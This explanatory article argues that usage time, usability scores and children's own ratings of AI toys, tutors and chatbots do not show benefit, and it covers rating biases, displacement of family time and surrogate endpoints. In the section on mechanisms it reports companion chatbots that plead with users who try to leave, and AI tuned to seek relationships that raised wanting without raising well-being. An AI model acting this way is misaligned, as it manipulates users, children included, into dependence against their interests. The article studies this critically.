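# Why engagement and usability do not show that an AI product helps children

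## What do engagement, usability and benefit mean for a child's AI product?

AI products for children are toys, robots, tutoring programs and chat services that use artificial intelligence to answer a child in speech or text. Makers and researchers mostly judge them by how long children use them, how much children like them and how easily children can operate them. Those scores describe a child's interaction with the product. Whether the child ends up knowing more, worrying less or getting on better with other people has to be measured separately.

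Talking toys are the newest of these products. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes them as essentially chatbots inside a stuffed animal or a small robot. With Haivivi's BubblePal, for example, the child presses a button and talks, and the toy answers. According to Global Toy News' *Haivivi BubblePal* (2026), it also stores the child's preferences and daily stories in long-term memory. Social robots add a body that moves. Qrobot, which Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied in family homes in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, is a desktop penguin that turns its head, tells stories and runs quizzes on spoken command. AI tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo talk pupils through schoolwork. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI let people exchange messages with invented characters, without aiming to teach. These categories overlap. For example, Common Sense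 Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, classes the robot Miko 3 as an AI toy.

### Engagement

Engagement, in the broad sense, is how much and how intently a child uses a product. Researchers have not agreed on a narrower definition. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* (Oertel, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 169 papers on robots and virtual characters. Some of the papers treat engagement as a state, so that a person is either engaged or not, and others treat it as a process of starting, maintaining and ending contact. Some mean engagement with the robot and others mean engagement with the task. The distinction matters because a child can be absorbed in a robot's puzzle but indifferent to the robot. Terms also vary in research on health apps. *User Engagement With mHealth Interventions to Promote Treatment Adherence and Self-Management*,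 a review of 292 studies, found 33 terms for engagement that at least two studies shared, including "satisfaction" and "acceptability". Two reports of "high engagement" may therefore describe different things, so it helps to know how each team measured it.

Researchers measure engagement by logging use, observing people or asking them questions. The usual method differs by field. Of 292 health-app studies, 160 counted log-ins or similar records, while Oertel and colleagues found that researchers who study robots rely on video and questionnaires.

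Logs record exact counts of sessions, minutes and button presses for every unit sold, but they cannot show whether anyone was there. *Measuring Engagement with Mental Health and Behavior Change Interventions* warns that people leave programs running in the background. A toy that tells a story for ten minutes logs the same ten minutes whether a child is listening or the room is empty. Parents may not even see accurate usage figures. According to a letter to Miko released by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer group, found that the parental controls on the company's robot gave parents misleading information about how much a child was using it. A drop in use is also ambiguous. Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, point out that people sometimes stop using a tool because they have got what they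 came for. A pupil might stop using an AI tutor, for example, because she now understands fractions.

Observation means watching, live or on video, for gaze, smiles, gestures and replies. It can show whether a child is listening closely or nobody is in the room. But the easiest signs to see can mislead. *Interaction design for socially assistive robots for people with developmental disabilities* (2023) treats gaze as usually a good sign of engagement, but cautions that some people with severe cognitive impairment look for a long time at whatever is in front of them. Observation also requires people to watch, so it tends to cover minutes of a child's life, whereas a log covers months.

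Self-report is cheaper, as *Automatic engagement estimation in smart education/learning settings* notes, and it is the most direct way to find out what using the product felt like. It is a poor measure of how much people use a product, because they are bad at estimating their own use. Young children also strongly tend to choose the highest rating on a scale.

### Usability and fun

Usability has a firmer definition. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018) defines it as how far particular users can reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort or money they use relative to the result. Satisfaction is how well their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the product meet their needs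 and expectations. ISO adds that usability is "not an attribute of a product". The same toy may be easy for a nine-year-old to use in a quiet bedroom and close to unusable for a four-year-old in a noisy kitchen.

Whether usability implies benefit depends on which goals the evaluator picks. A usability test for the goal "get the toy to tell a story" takes ten minutes and shows nothing about learning. If the goal is "know fifty more words by summer", the test has to measure learning, and usability comes close to meaning benefit. The ISO standard allows goals of this second kind. Its 2018 edition widened the range of goals to include personal outcomes, and it states that sufficient usability will bring users the intended personal and social benefits. But a half-hour test session cannot measure progress toward such a long-term goal, and neither can a questionnaire like the System Usability Scale,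 whose ten items yield a score from 0 to 100 for how easy people found the product to use. ISO also lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome from usability, so a product with an excellent usability score can still cause harm. Its definition of harm covers health, safety, finances and the environment, which would include a child talking less with her parents only on a broad reading.

Of the three parts of ISO usability, satisfaction fits children worst because it assumes the user has a goal, such as buying a train ticket, and a child at play often wants only to play. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) recounts how researchers in child-computer interaction, the field that designs and evaluates technology for and with children, replaced satisfaction with fun. The Fun Toolkit of 2002 began as an attempt to apply ISO usability to children. Its inventors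 reasoned that designers of children's technology have to provide fun and that children seek it. Usability research was also widening at the time to include the user's whole experience. Read and Horton favour describing children's fun as playing for pleasure, which means freely choosing to do something for its own sake. The toolkit has a smiley-face scale, a ranking task and a small table that asks whether the child would like to do the activity again, which is close to asking about engagement.

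Unlike work that merges the two ideas, *All work and no play*, a 2006 paper that Read co-wrote, treats fun and usability as completely separate. It adds that something can be engaging without being fun, such as a paper test. Keeping fun and usability apart seems better, because a rise in a combined score could come from easier buttons or funnier jokes, and it would be hard to tell which.

### Benefit

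Benefit is an improvement in the child's learning, well-being or relationships that would not have happened without the product. Write Y₁ for how the child fares with the product, and Y₀ for how the same child would have fared over the same months without it. Then

benefit = Y₁ − Y₀.

Nobody can observe both quantities for one child over the same months, so researchers compare groups. Leaving out Y₀ is the common mistake, and it can make a harmful product look helpful. Suppose a five-year-old names 40 pictures correctly in January and 52 in April, after three months with a talking toy. The 30% gain is real, but five-year-olds learn words anyway. If this child would have reached 50 without the toy, the benefit is 2 words. If the toy replaced the half hour when a parent used to read aloud, and that reading would have brought the child to 55, the benefit is minus 3 words, even though the score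 rose by 12.

Miko's marketing has the same gap. In the letter from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal quote a claim from the company's website that, over three months, "kids who actively used Miko" gained 55% or more in speaking proficiency and 46% or more in physical activity. The senators ask whether a specific study supports these numbers. The claim, as quoted, includes no figure for children without the robot. It also covers only children who kept using the robot, who may be keener than others or have parents with more time. Another listed gain, 55% or more in "engagement with academic activities", may only measure time spent on the robot's own lessons.

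The comparison can be simple. In Haivivi's *The Aliveness Barrier*, a 2025 interview, founder Li Yong describes a sick child who refused to drink water. The toy, in the voice of the cartoon character Peppa Pig, said it wanted to play but the child had to drink first, and the child drank at once. This is one anecdote from a man who sells the toy, but it is better evidence of benefit than total minutes of use. It roughly compares the child's behavior before and after the toy spoke, and the change happened too quickly for growing up to explain it.

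Enjoyment counts towards a child's well-being, so it is fair to argue that a toy children enjoy has done its job. But judging how much the toy adds requires a comparison with what the child would otherwise have been enjoying. The marketing also often goes beyond fun. Li says that Haivivi never made claims about education, yet Global Toy News presents BubblePal as a "professional toddler learning toy" that builds vocabulary and social skills. Evidence that children enjoy the toy cannot show whether they have gained those skills afterwards.

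### Four classes of outcome

Meng and colleagues sort the effects of a child's robot into four classes, which also work for other products. Engagement outcomes include time on the device, enjoyment, attachment and usability. Affective outcomes are changes in the child's emotional state, such as less anxiety. Transfer outcomes concern whether a skill or motive the child gained with the product carries over to settings without it. Ecological outcomes are changes in the child's home, such as in who spends time with whom, how parents join in, and daily routines.

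Nora, a hypothetical shy six-year-old, gets a talking fox for her birthday, advertised on the box as a way to help her make conversation. Eight weeks later, her engagement is very high. The app records 35 minutes of use a day, and she gives the fox the biggest smile on the rating scale.

She used to lie awake worrying about school. Now she tells the fox about her day and is asleep in ten minutes. That emotional gain is real, and her parents are right to value it.

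The fox has also taught her to ask a question back when someone speaks to her, and she does it nearly every time with the fox. The skill has not transferred to lunch at school, where she is as silent as before. Other six-year-olds interrupt, change the subject and walk off, and the fox never gave her practice at handling that.

At home, Nora's father used to spend 25 minutes reading and chatting with her at bedtime, and now he spends ten. Those lost 15 minutes are displacement, where the product takes time from another activity. Nora also used to go to her father after a bad day, and now she goes to the fox. This is reorientation, a change in whom or what a child turns to for play, comfort or help, and it could have happened even if the bedtime minutes had stayed the same. It is harmful when the child turns from people to the product and is worse off as a result. Children can also turn back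 towards people, and Meng and colleagues use "reorientation" for this. They treat displacement as a hypothesis because they had no time diaries or usage logs to test it.

In a different family, the 35 minutes with the same fox might replace cartoons, the father might join in, and Nora might try her questions on her grandmother, but the usage log would look the same.

The four classes also don't add up to a single score. Some parents would accept a shorter bedtime chat if it meant their child slept, and Meng and colleagues argue that relief from anxiety is valuable in itself. If an evaluator reports only the 35 minutes, parents can't see that they have this choice.

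### Why usage figures dominate

BubblePal went on sale in August 2024. By 13 September, Haivivi (2024) had announced that children were spending over 30 minutes a day with it and called this "a clear sign that it's filling an important role in their lives". The toy had been on sale for about six weeks at most, too short a time for any study of children's language or friendships to have reported. Minutes of use are a proxy here, a quantity that someone measures because it is cheaper or quicker to get than the one that matters.

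Other makers offer the same sort of evidence. The shop page of bondu, an AI plush toy, lists "Hours of engagement through stories, games, and conversation" among the reasons parents love it. An undated brochure from Miko advertises 2 million play sessions and 120 million answered questions. Neither figure shows whether the answers helped the children.

Engagement is also easier to measure than learning. A connected product can log its own use, while measuring learning takes a suitable test, a comparison group and time. In *All work and no play*, researchers gave school revision software to 25 seven- and eight-year-olds and wanted to test their learning before and after. One program drew ten questions at random from the whole infant science curriculum, so a child might see hardly anything that the later test covered, though the researchers could still ask how much fun the child had.

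Companies also have a financial reason to want engagement. A company that sells a subscription, as Miko does, needs the child to keep coming back. The link is looser for Curio, which sells its talking toys with "no subscription, no extra tier", but one-off sales also depend on use because buyers return toys that disappoint them. Li puts BubblePal's early return rate at over 30% and the later one at around 20%. He also says that all of Haivivi's research and development must serve one core metric, "aliveness", which is a quality of the toy. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Beyond the Engagement Trap* warns of AI systems that optimize in real time for "time spent". It also suggests that products built around children's development may engage them more in the long run, and mentions early evidence for this without describing it. If that is right, a company planning for the long run would have a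 commercial reason to measure benefit.

Many academic researchers also rely on engagement, even though they have no subscriptions to sell. A study does have to establish engagement first, because a child who will not go near a robot cannot learn from it. Meng and colleagues see a problem when researchers then treat engagement as evidence that the robot helps. Smith and colleagues report the same habit in digital mental health, where studies often present usage as an outcome in itself.

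Checking whether usage is a good proxy for benefit requires measuring both in the same people. In *Exploring Engagement With and Effectiveness of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Bakhti, Daler and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven studies of such tools among young people of different ethnicities. Three looked mainly at engagement, three at effectiveness, and one at both. There is more evidence for depression. Smith and colleagues cite a review in which 14 studies compared usage with results, and nine found that people who engaged more also improved more. Usage is therefore some evidence of benefit for depression. Even in those nine studies, though, improvement may have led to more engagement, since depression saps motivation and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep logging in.

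## How far can children's own ratings be trusted?

Children's ratings are fairly reliable for telling a clearly better product from a worse one. They are much less reliable as absolute scores, because many children praise nearly anything an adult shows them.

### The Fun Toolkit

The main instrument in the Fun Toolkit is the Smileyometer, on which the child marks one of five faces running from "Awful" to "Brilliant". The middle face has a slight smile because children read a straight mouth as bored or irritated, so three of the five faces are arguably happy. On the Again-Again table, the child ticks yes, maybe or no to show whether they want to repeat the activity. In the Fun Sorter, children rank several products, for example from most to least fun.

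The inventors meant researchers to combine these tools, and to use the Smileyometer both before and after the child tries the product. The first rating records what the child expects. Of the 87 papers using the Smileyometer that Read and Horton reviewed, 54 used it only afterwards. Without the first rating, researchers can't distinguish a child who came to like the robot by using it from one who would have ticked "Brilliant" before trying it.

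In three early studies from 2002, with 116 children aged 6 to 10, about 60% gave top scores both before and after use. In 2006, Read and a colleague had 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 to 13 rate a set of online games. Over 40% of the younger group gave every game the same score, compared with under 10% of the older group. Identical scores can't show which game is better. The younger children also gave higher scores on average (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.49), so a product for eight-year-olds may look better than an equally good one for twelve-year-olds.

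Read and Horton's newer data show the scale in a better light. They had 135 children aged 8 to 11 rate three tabletop games each, before and after playing, and only four children ticked "Brilliant" every time. This result isn't directly comparable with the 60% figure, because a child had to tick the top face six times to count here, but only twice in 2002.

Their preschool study is a fairer comparison. Three- and four-year-olds rated short learning activities over four weeks, and the share who chose the top face both before and after rose from 14% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. That is still below 60%, but the rise is hard to interpret. The later activities may have been more fun, or the children may have grown fond of the researchers, and Read and Horton say they cannot separate the two. It is also unclear how much these ratings mean at this age. Adults filled in many of the sheets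 while the children pointed, and one researcher couldn't tell whether the children understood the scale or were just obeying the instruction to point to a face. One child chose "not very good" after visibly enjoying the activity.

### Who asks, and in what order

Children sometimes give the answer they think the adult wants. Van der Sluis, van Dijk and Perloy (2012), in *Measuring Fun and Enjoyment of Children in a Museum*, call this the experimenter effect. When researchers bring a robot they built into a classroom and then ask the children how much fun it was, this effect can inflate the scores. Read and Horton also cite a 2020 study in which women's voices seemed to reduce extreme positive ratings.

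The order of testing may also affect ratings. In the tabletop study, children who played the card game Top Trumps first gave it 3.95 on average, while those who played it third gave it 3.33. The average for the matching game Dobble fell from 3.71 to 3.21. Playing order could therefore shift a game's score by nearly as much as the overall gap of 0.75 between the most popular game, a plastic shark that snaps at the players, and Dobble, one of the lowest rated. The effect is uncertain, since each average comes from about 30 to 40 children and scores for the other two games did not drop. If it is real, a company that tests only its own toy may get inflated ratings, because children always play that toy first.

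Hall, Hume and Tazzyman, in *Five Degrees of Happiness*, had a related problem when they tested two versions of a learning game for 9- to 11-year-olds, one controlled by dragging icons and the other by text menus. In a pilot, 12 children rated whichever version they tried first so highly that the second had no room to score better. The team then used a five-point scale with more expressive faces with 71 children, half of whom started with each version. The ratings still barely differed. But when each child got a gold star to stick on the better version, 92% chose the icons, a strong preference that had barely shown in the ratings.

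Hall and colleagues then looked for a scale that children would use in full. They included homework among the things to rate, expecting that someone would pick the bottom face for it. None of 23 children picked the bottom face when it was slightly unhappy, and four of 26 picked it when it was neutral, for homework only. The answers spread across the whole scale only when all five faces were smiling.

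That final version works well for comparing two pleasant games, but not for testing a talking toy that might frighten or upset someone, because a child who hated the toy would have no face to pick to show it. Children do use the bottom of a scale when things go badly enough. Read and Horton point to a robot study in which some children ticked "Awful".

### Making children choose

The gold star works because a child cannot give it to both versions. "This or That", a method for preschoolers described in *Making choices and mixing methods* (Zaman, 2011), uses the same idea. The child first plays with the products. An adult then asks direct questions about which one the child prefers, and the child answers by pointing. Finally, the adult asks why, to link features of the product to what the child liked about using it. The child does not need to read or to know how "really good" differs from "brilliant".

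It's less clear that the method beats a rating scale. Zaman and colleagues reported in 2013 that it outperformed the Smileyometer with preschoolers. Read and Horton object that the two games in that test were very similar and that the children had not rated them before playing. If the games were about equally fun, then similar smiley scores were accurate. In an older food study, *Measuring food liking in children* (1999), Leon, Couronne and colleagues had 169 children aged 4 to 10 judge biscuits with five different jams. Sorting the biscuits into categories of liking separated them slightly better than the other methods, including choosing between pairs.

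Forced choices also hide how much the child cares. A child who finds both robots dull will still point at one of them.

### What a System Usability Scale score can rule out

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has a built-in defence against children who agree with everything. Lombardi, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *Would you let a humanoid play storytelling with your child?*, explain how it works. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are praise, such as "I thought the system was easy to use". The even-numbered ones are complaints, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". To score a praise item, subtract 1 from the answer. To score a complaint, subtract the answer from 5. Each item then yields 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 stretches it to a scale of 0 to 100:

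SUS = 2.5 × [(x₁ − 1) + (5 − x₂) + (x₃ − 1) + … + (5 − x₁₀)]

Take a child who strongly agrees with all ten statements. The five praise items earn 4 points each and the five complaints earn nothing, so the score is 2.5 × 20 = 50. Some other patterns:

| Answer to every praise item | Answer to every complaint | SUS score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 75 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 |

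Anyone who gives every item the same answer scores 50, because the questionnaire balances praise with complaints. Yes-saying therefore cannot explain a score as high as the mean of 98.16 that Meng and colleagues report for Qrobot, the desktop penguin. If a fraction p of the raters agreed with everything and the rest gave perfect scores, the mean would be 100 − 50p, so p could be at most 3.7%, or about one rater in 27. The argument fails if someone simplifies the questionnaire for children by turning the complaints into praise, because a child who agrees with everything then scores 100.

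A perfect score has several other possible explanations. A child who understands the items and wants to please will agree with the praise and reject the complaints. An adult who reads the items aloud can accidentally produce the same result, for example by softening a complaint into "It wasn't too hard, was it?" As the last two rows of the table show, two children may both think a robot is fairly easy to use, but the one who prefers the ends of the scale scores 100 and the other scores 75.

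The high SUS score may also mean that the robot really is easy to use. If a child only has to ask for a story to get one, little can go wrong. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, but watching children use the robot would help. If a child asks for a quiz five times without help and gets one each time, the high score is probably deserved.

Lombardi and colleagues built their storytelling robot with children in mind, including autistic children, but the 26 participants who rated it were adults with an average age of about 40. The team sensibly presents this as a first step before involving children. Adults can notice that a robot mishears people, but they are a poor guide to how a six-year-old would cope with it.

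### Versions of the scale for children

The SUS contains phrases that are hard for an eight-year-old, such as "unnecessarily complex", so researchers have reworded it. *Adaptation of the System Usability Scale for User Testing with Children* (2020) describes a pilot in which four primary school teachers helped to simplify the statements. Thirty children aged 7 to 11 then answered them after doing puzzles in mobile apps. The children mostly understood the wording, but the researchers found support for construct validity, meaning that an item measures what it is supposed to measure, for only four of the ten statements. The answers also fell into four clusters, two of which were reliable. These results give little support for adding all ten answers into one score and comparing it with adult benchmarks.

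In *SUStory*, Chen (2024) tested a children's version of the System Usability Scale on two chatbots that helped children keep a sleep diary, one by text and one by voice. Five children used both. Both chatbots scored above 90, compared with a usual average of around 68 to 70, yet in interviews the children said they preferred the voice chatbot. The children also answered 65% of the items in under four seconds, roughly the time a ten-year-old needs just to read one. Chen concludes that the children's tendency to choose extreme answers distorted the scores.

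The speed is a real warning sign, but the other evidence is weaker. Chen points out that most answers were 1s or 5s, but that is true of any very high score. A child who scores above 90 has lost at most three of the 40 points, so at least seven of the ten answers must be at an end of the scale. The SUS's failure to detect the preference isn't decisive either, because it mainly measures ease of use, and two chatbots can be equally easy to use while one is nicer to talk to.

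To address this, Chen turned the questionnaire into a board game. The child helps Dozzz, a duckling who dreams of becoming a swan, and moves forward by answering each question with a colourful card. Quick answers were much rarer among the 35 children who played it, aged 8 to 12, than among the five in the pilot, and the children used the middle of the scale more. This is encouraging, but the two groups were different children, and a wider spread of answers does not mean the answers are more accurate, since random answers are spread out too. Dozzz is also the character of the chatbot under test, and the experimenter told the children that they were Dozzz and should filter out negativity, which probably encouraged favourable ratings.

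### What children said about Lilo

Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Lilo*, built a simulated group chat in which children practise handling a quarrel, then asked them to rate liking and usefulness separately. In the chat, an AI boy refuses to invite an AI girl to his birthday party, the child joins the conversation, and a mentor character called Lilo comments with red, yellow and green lights. Twenty-eight children aged 9 to 11 each did one session of about an hour over Zoom, and 26 of them gave usable survey answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

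The children were keen to have Lilo available (average rating 6.46) and to recommend it to friends (6.38). They were less sure that it would help them cope when someone was unpleasant to them (5.85), respond when another child was the target (5.50), or avoid being unpleasant themselves (5.54). Their ratings also varied more on these three items, with standard deviations from 1.19 to 1.56, compared with 0.81 for wanting to use it.

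This gap is a mild reason to trust children's ratings, because children who only wanted to please the experimenter would have had no reason to rate usefulness lower. The children in the study also reported feeling better able to cope with unpleasant messages after the session (up from 4.85 to 5.77), but not significantly better able to recognise them, a skill Lilo was not designed to teach.

But the usefulness ratings are still predictions, and Elbaum and colleagues did not measure later behavior to check them. One girl said that her friends had fought that same day and she had failed to make peace, but that she now thought she had learned how to do it better. The researchers could have called her two weeks later to ask how the next fight went. They acknowledge that the study had no control group and that an experimenter read the questions aloud, so a wish to answer positively could explain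 some of the rise. They also cite a trial of similar training for adults, in which gains in skill carried over to new situations but gains in confidence did not. Children's confidence that they can cope is therefore an unreliable measure of how well they will.

### What a good rating supports

There is still a decent case for asking children. In a 2012 study that Read and Horton recount, adults predicted how much 6- and 7-year-olds would like three products. The children gave 4.8 to the product the adults expected to do best, and about 3.5 to the two they expected to do moderately well. The shark game also won its comparison, as the researchers had guessed from watching the children play. Read and Horton add that scores are high partly because researchers try not to give children anything unpleasant to rate.

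Children's ratings can also reveal faults in a product. In one small study, four-year-olds who had trouble interacting with a product gave it low scores. The lowest-rated part of Lilo was the feedback at the end of the conversation (5.38), so a designer would know what to work on first. In interviews, the children also said they wanted to send several messages in a row, as they would in a real chat, which scores alone could not have shown.

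Low ratings deserve more weight than high ones, because most of the biases raise ratings. Suppose that 90% of children who love a toy tick the top face, as do 60% of children who find it just all right. A top rating then multiplies the odds that a child loves the toy by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while any lower rating divides those odds by 0.4/0.1, or 4. These percentages are invented, but low ratings are more informative whenever children give top ratings readily.

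A good Smileyometer score supports the claim that children enjoyed the product that day, if they also gave a rating beforehand and had something else to compare it with. A good SUS score supports the claim that they found it easy to use, especially if someone watched them manage without help. If children rank a talking fox above a picture book on the Fun Sorter, the fox's maker can fairly say that these children had more fun with it, but not that they learned more words from it.

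## Why can engagement rise while benefit falls?

Engagement can rise while benefit falls when the extra minutes replace something better, when a design feature adds minutes that do nothing for the child, or when the child keeps using the product on impulse. The heaviest users also often differed from lighter users before they started, which can hide the product's real effect.

### Four mechanisms

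Time spent on an app can displace interaction with a parent. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*, Alexis Hiniker describes how her team watched children aged 4 to 6 play in a lab with a parent, once with ordinary toys such as Lego and crayons, and once with the child's favourite tablet games. With the tablet, children talked to their parents less, and were more likely to ignore them or trail off mid-sentence. Parents joined in less and more often looked bored or wandered away. The tablet sessions would still have looked successful in a usage log, because it wouldn't have recorded how the parent and child interacted.

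How much conversation was lost depended on the app. Games that demanded constant reactions crowded out the parent, but with drawing apps and open-ended exploring games, children explained what was on the screen and invited the parent to share it. Usage time alone therefore doesn't show how much conversation was lost. The study covered lab visits rather than months at home, so it can't show whether the lost conversation did lasting harm.

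A design feature can also raise engagement without increasing benefit. Suppose the maker of an AI maths tutor makes it warmer, so that it jokes and says it missed the child over the weekend. Children may enjoy the tutor more but learn no more maths. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a similar change on adults. They adjusted a language model's internal activity so that its replies did more or less to encourage a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with it at different settings for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks.

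People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones, but not more helpful. After a month, the two groups did not differ discernibly in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. Because the researchers fixed the amount of chatting, the trial could show a rise in appeal but not in time spent chatting. However, the relationship-seeking versions also raised people's wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points, so people would probably have chatted more if they had been free to. Other features are meant to increase chatting time directly, such as the pleas some companion chatbots make when a user tries to say goodbye.

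Impulse is harder to detect, because a child who can't stop watching looks the same as one who is enjoying it. Hiniker and her colleagues built an app called Coco's Videos, in which preschoolers planned a playlist of YouTube videos. Sometimes the playlist ended as planned, and sometimes more videos started automatically. When the videos stopped, children regularly put the tablet away themselves and often announced what they would do next, even though they knew they could watch more. With autoplay, they stayed longer and parents had to step in more often. "As soon as the next one starts, it's so much harder to stop," co-author Julie Kientz said in the University of Washington's account. The same videos were available either way, so the extra viewing is poor evidence that the children valued it.

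Psychologists separate "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. Kirk and colleagues found that one can rise while the other falls. The relationship-seeking versions of the AI were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. About 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more, as we would expect of happy users, but 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Return visits from this second group would be a misleading sign of enjoyment.

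Finally, heavy users often differ from light users before they open the product. Suppose an AI tutor teaches nothing. Keen pupils use it for an hour a week and gain 12 points over the term because of their teacher and homework. Other pupils use it for ten minutes a week and gain 6. The maker can truthfully report that heavy users gained twice as much. The "5 percent problem" raises a similar concern, because a maker reports gains only for the few pupils who used a tutor as much as the maker recommended.

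The bias can also make a harmless product look harmful. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes the same one-way pattern and links it to wanting escape and company. If unhappy teenagers seek out a chatbot, its heavy users will be unhappy on average even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

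Statistical adjustment does not reliably fix this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of experts from 15 online platforms, who expected this bias because active users differ from other users in things like free time. The paper cites a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music-streaming company. Compared with the experiment's results, estimates from usage data alone were often biased despite rich statistical controls, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

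### An invented example

Take an imaginary storytelling toy that a child uses for t minutes a day, and suppose that her benefit, in points, is

B(t) = 6√t − 0.6t.

These numbers are invented. The first term is what she gains from the stories. It keeps growing, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, because the early stories bring the most new words. The second term is the family talk she loses, at a steady 0.6 points a minute.

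Benefit peaks when the gain from one more minute equals the loss. This happens when 3/√t = 0.6, so √t = 5 and t = 25. At that point B = 30 − 15 = 15. Benefit falls back to zero when 6√t = 0.6t, at t = 100.

| Minutes a day | Gain from stories | Lost family talk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 18 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 16 | 24 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 25 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 36 | 36 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
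| 64 | 48 | 38.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Now suppose the maker runs a pilot with a prototype that has only a few stories, so children use it for 4 to 16 minutes a day. Children who use it more benefit more, from 9.6 points at 4 minutes to 14.4 at 16 minutes. The team measures engagement and benefit properly, and correctly reports that they rise together.

The team makes a mistake if it then treats minutes as a safe guide. An update with endless stories takes the typical child from 16 minutes to 64. This quadruples use but cuts benefit by a third, to the level of a child who plays for 4 minutes. If the team keeps testing only the words that the toy teaches, it will never notice the drop, because the gain in those words, 6√t, keeps rising as minutes increase.

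Averages can also be misleading. If half the children use the toy for 1 minute and half for 49, the average is the ideal 25 minutes, but the average benefit is (5.4 + 12.6)/2 = 9 points, not 15, because no child uses it for close to 25 minutes.

### When can a proxy replace the real outcome?

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A cancer trial can wait years to count deaths, or it can measure tumour growth much sooner. Statisticians call the quicker measure a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for one. As *Informed decision‐making* reports, a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, puts his criteria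 as four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the treatment's whole effect has to run through the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Another problem is that researchers measure the surrogate after treatment starts, so even in a randomised trial something else, such as a patient's general health, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical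 use.

These conditions are still useful for thinking about toys. Researchers can't check the fourth condition for minutes of use in a trial that compares a talking fox with no fox, because every child in the comparison group has zero minutes and the two groups have no children with equal minutes to compare. A trial of two versions of the fox would work better, with one that waits for the child to answer and one that keeps talking. If children who use the fox that waits learn more words than children who use the other fox for the same 30 minutes a day, then minutes are not a valid surrogate for word learning.

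Meeting the fourth condition isn't enough either. In the invented example, benefit depends only on minutes, so the condition holds fully. But an update that moves every child from 16 minutes to 36 leaves benefit unchanged at 14.4 points. A test on minutes would show a large effect even though the update had no effect on benefit.

A treatment can also improve a surrogate but make the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined this as the "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can happen when a surrogate meets established criteria. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a type of abnormal heart rhythm, are more likely to die of heart problems. A drug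 was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias, but later trials showed that it significantly raised the risk of cardiac death.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe several ways that a surrogate, such as engagement, can rise while the outcome gets worse. The treatment may do harm without acting through the surrogate, as when a toy calls out for attention and interrupts family talk outside the minutes recorded in its log. A hidden cause, such as a pupil's keenness, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others.

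*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a change to a streaming service that makes loyal subscribers watch much more but slightly puts off people who were close to cancelling. Total viewing rises even though subscriptions fall.

An AI tutor could do the same by adding daily streaks. Suppose the keen half of a class responds by spending 20 extra minutes a week on material they already know. The struggling half, who were the ones learning from the tutor, are embarrassed by their broken streaks and use it for 5 minutes less. Average use rises by 7.5 minutes a week, but the class learns less.

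Most of the industry experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together said that such reversals are rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is evidence against expecting reversals everywhere. But the long-run outcomes were business measures, such as how many people still use a service months later. The experiments show that early engagement usually predicts later engagement, but they don't show whether users are better off.

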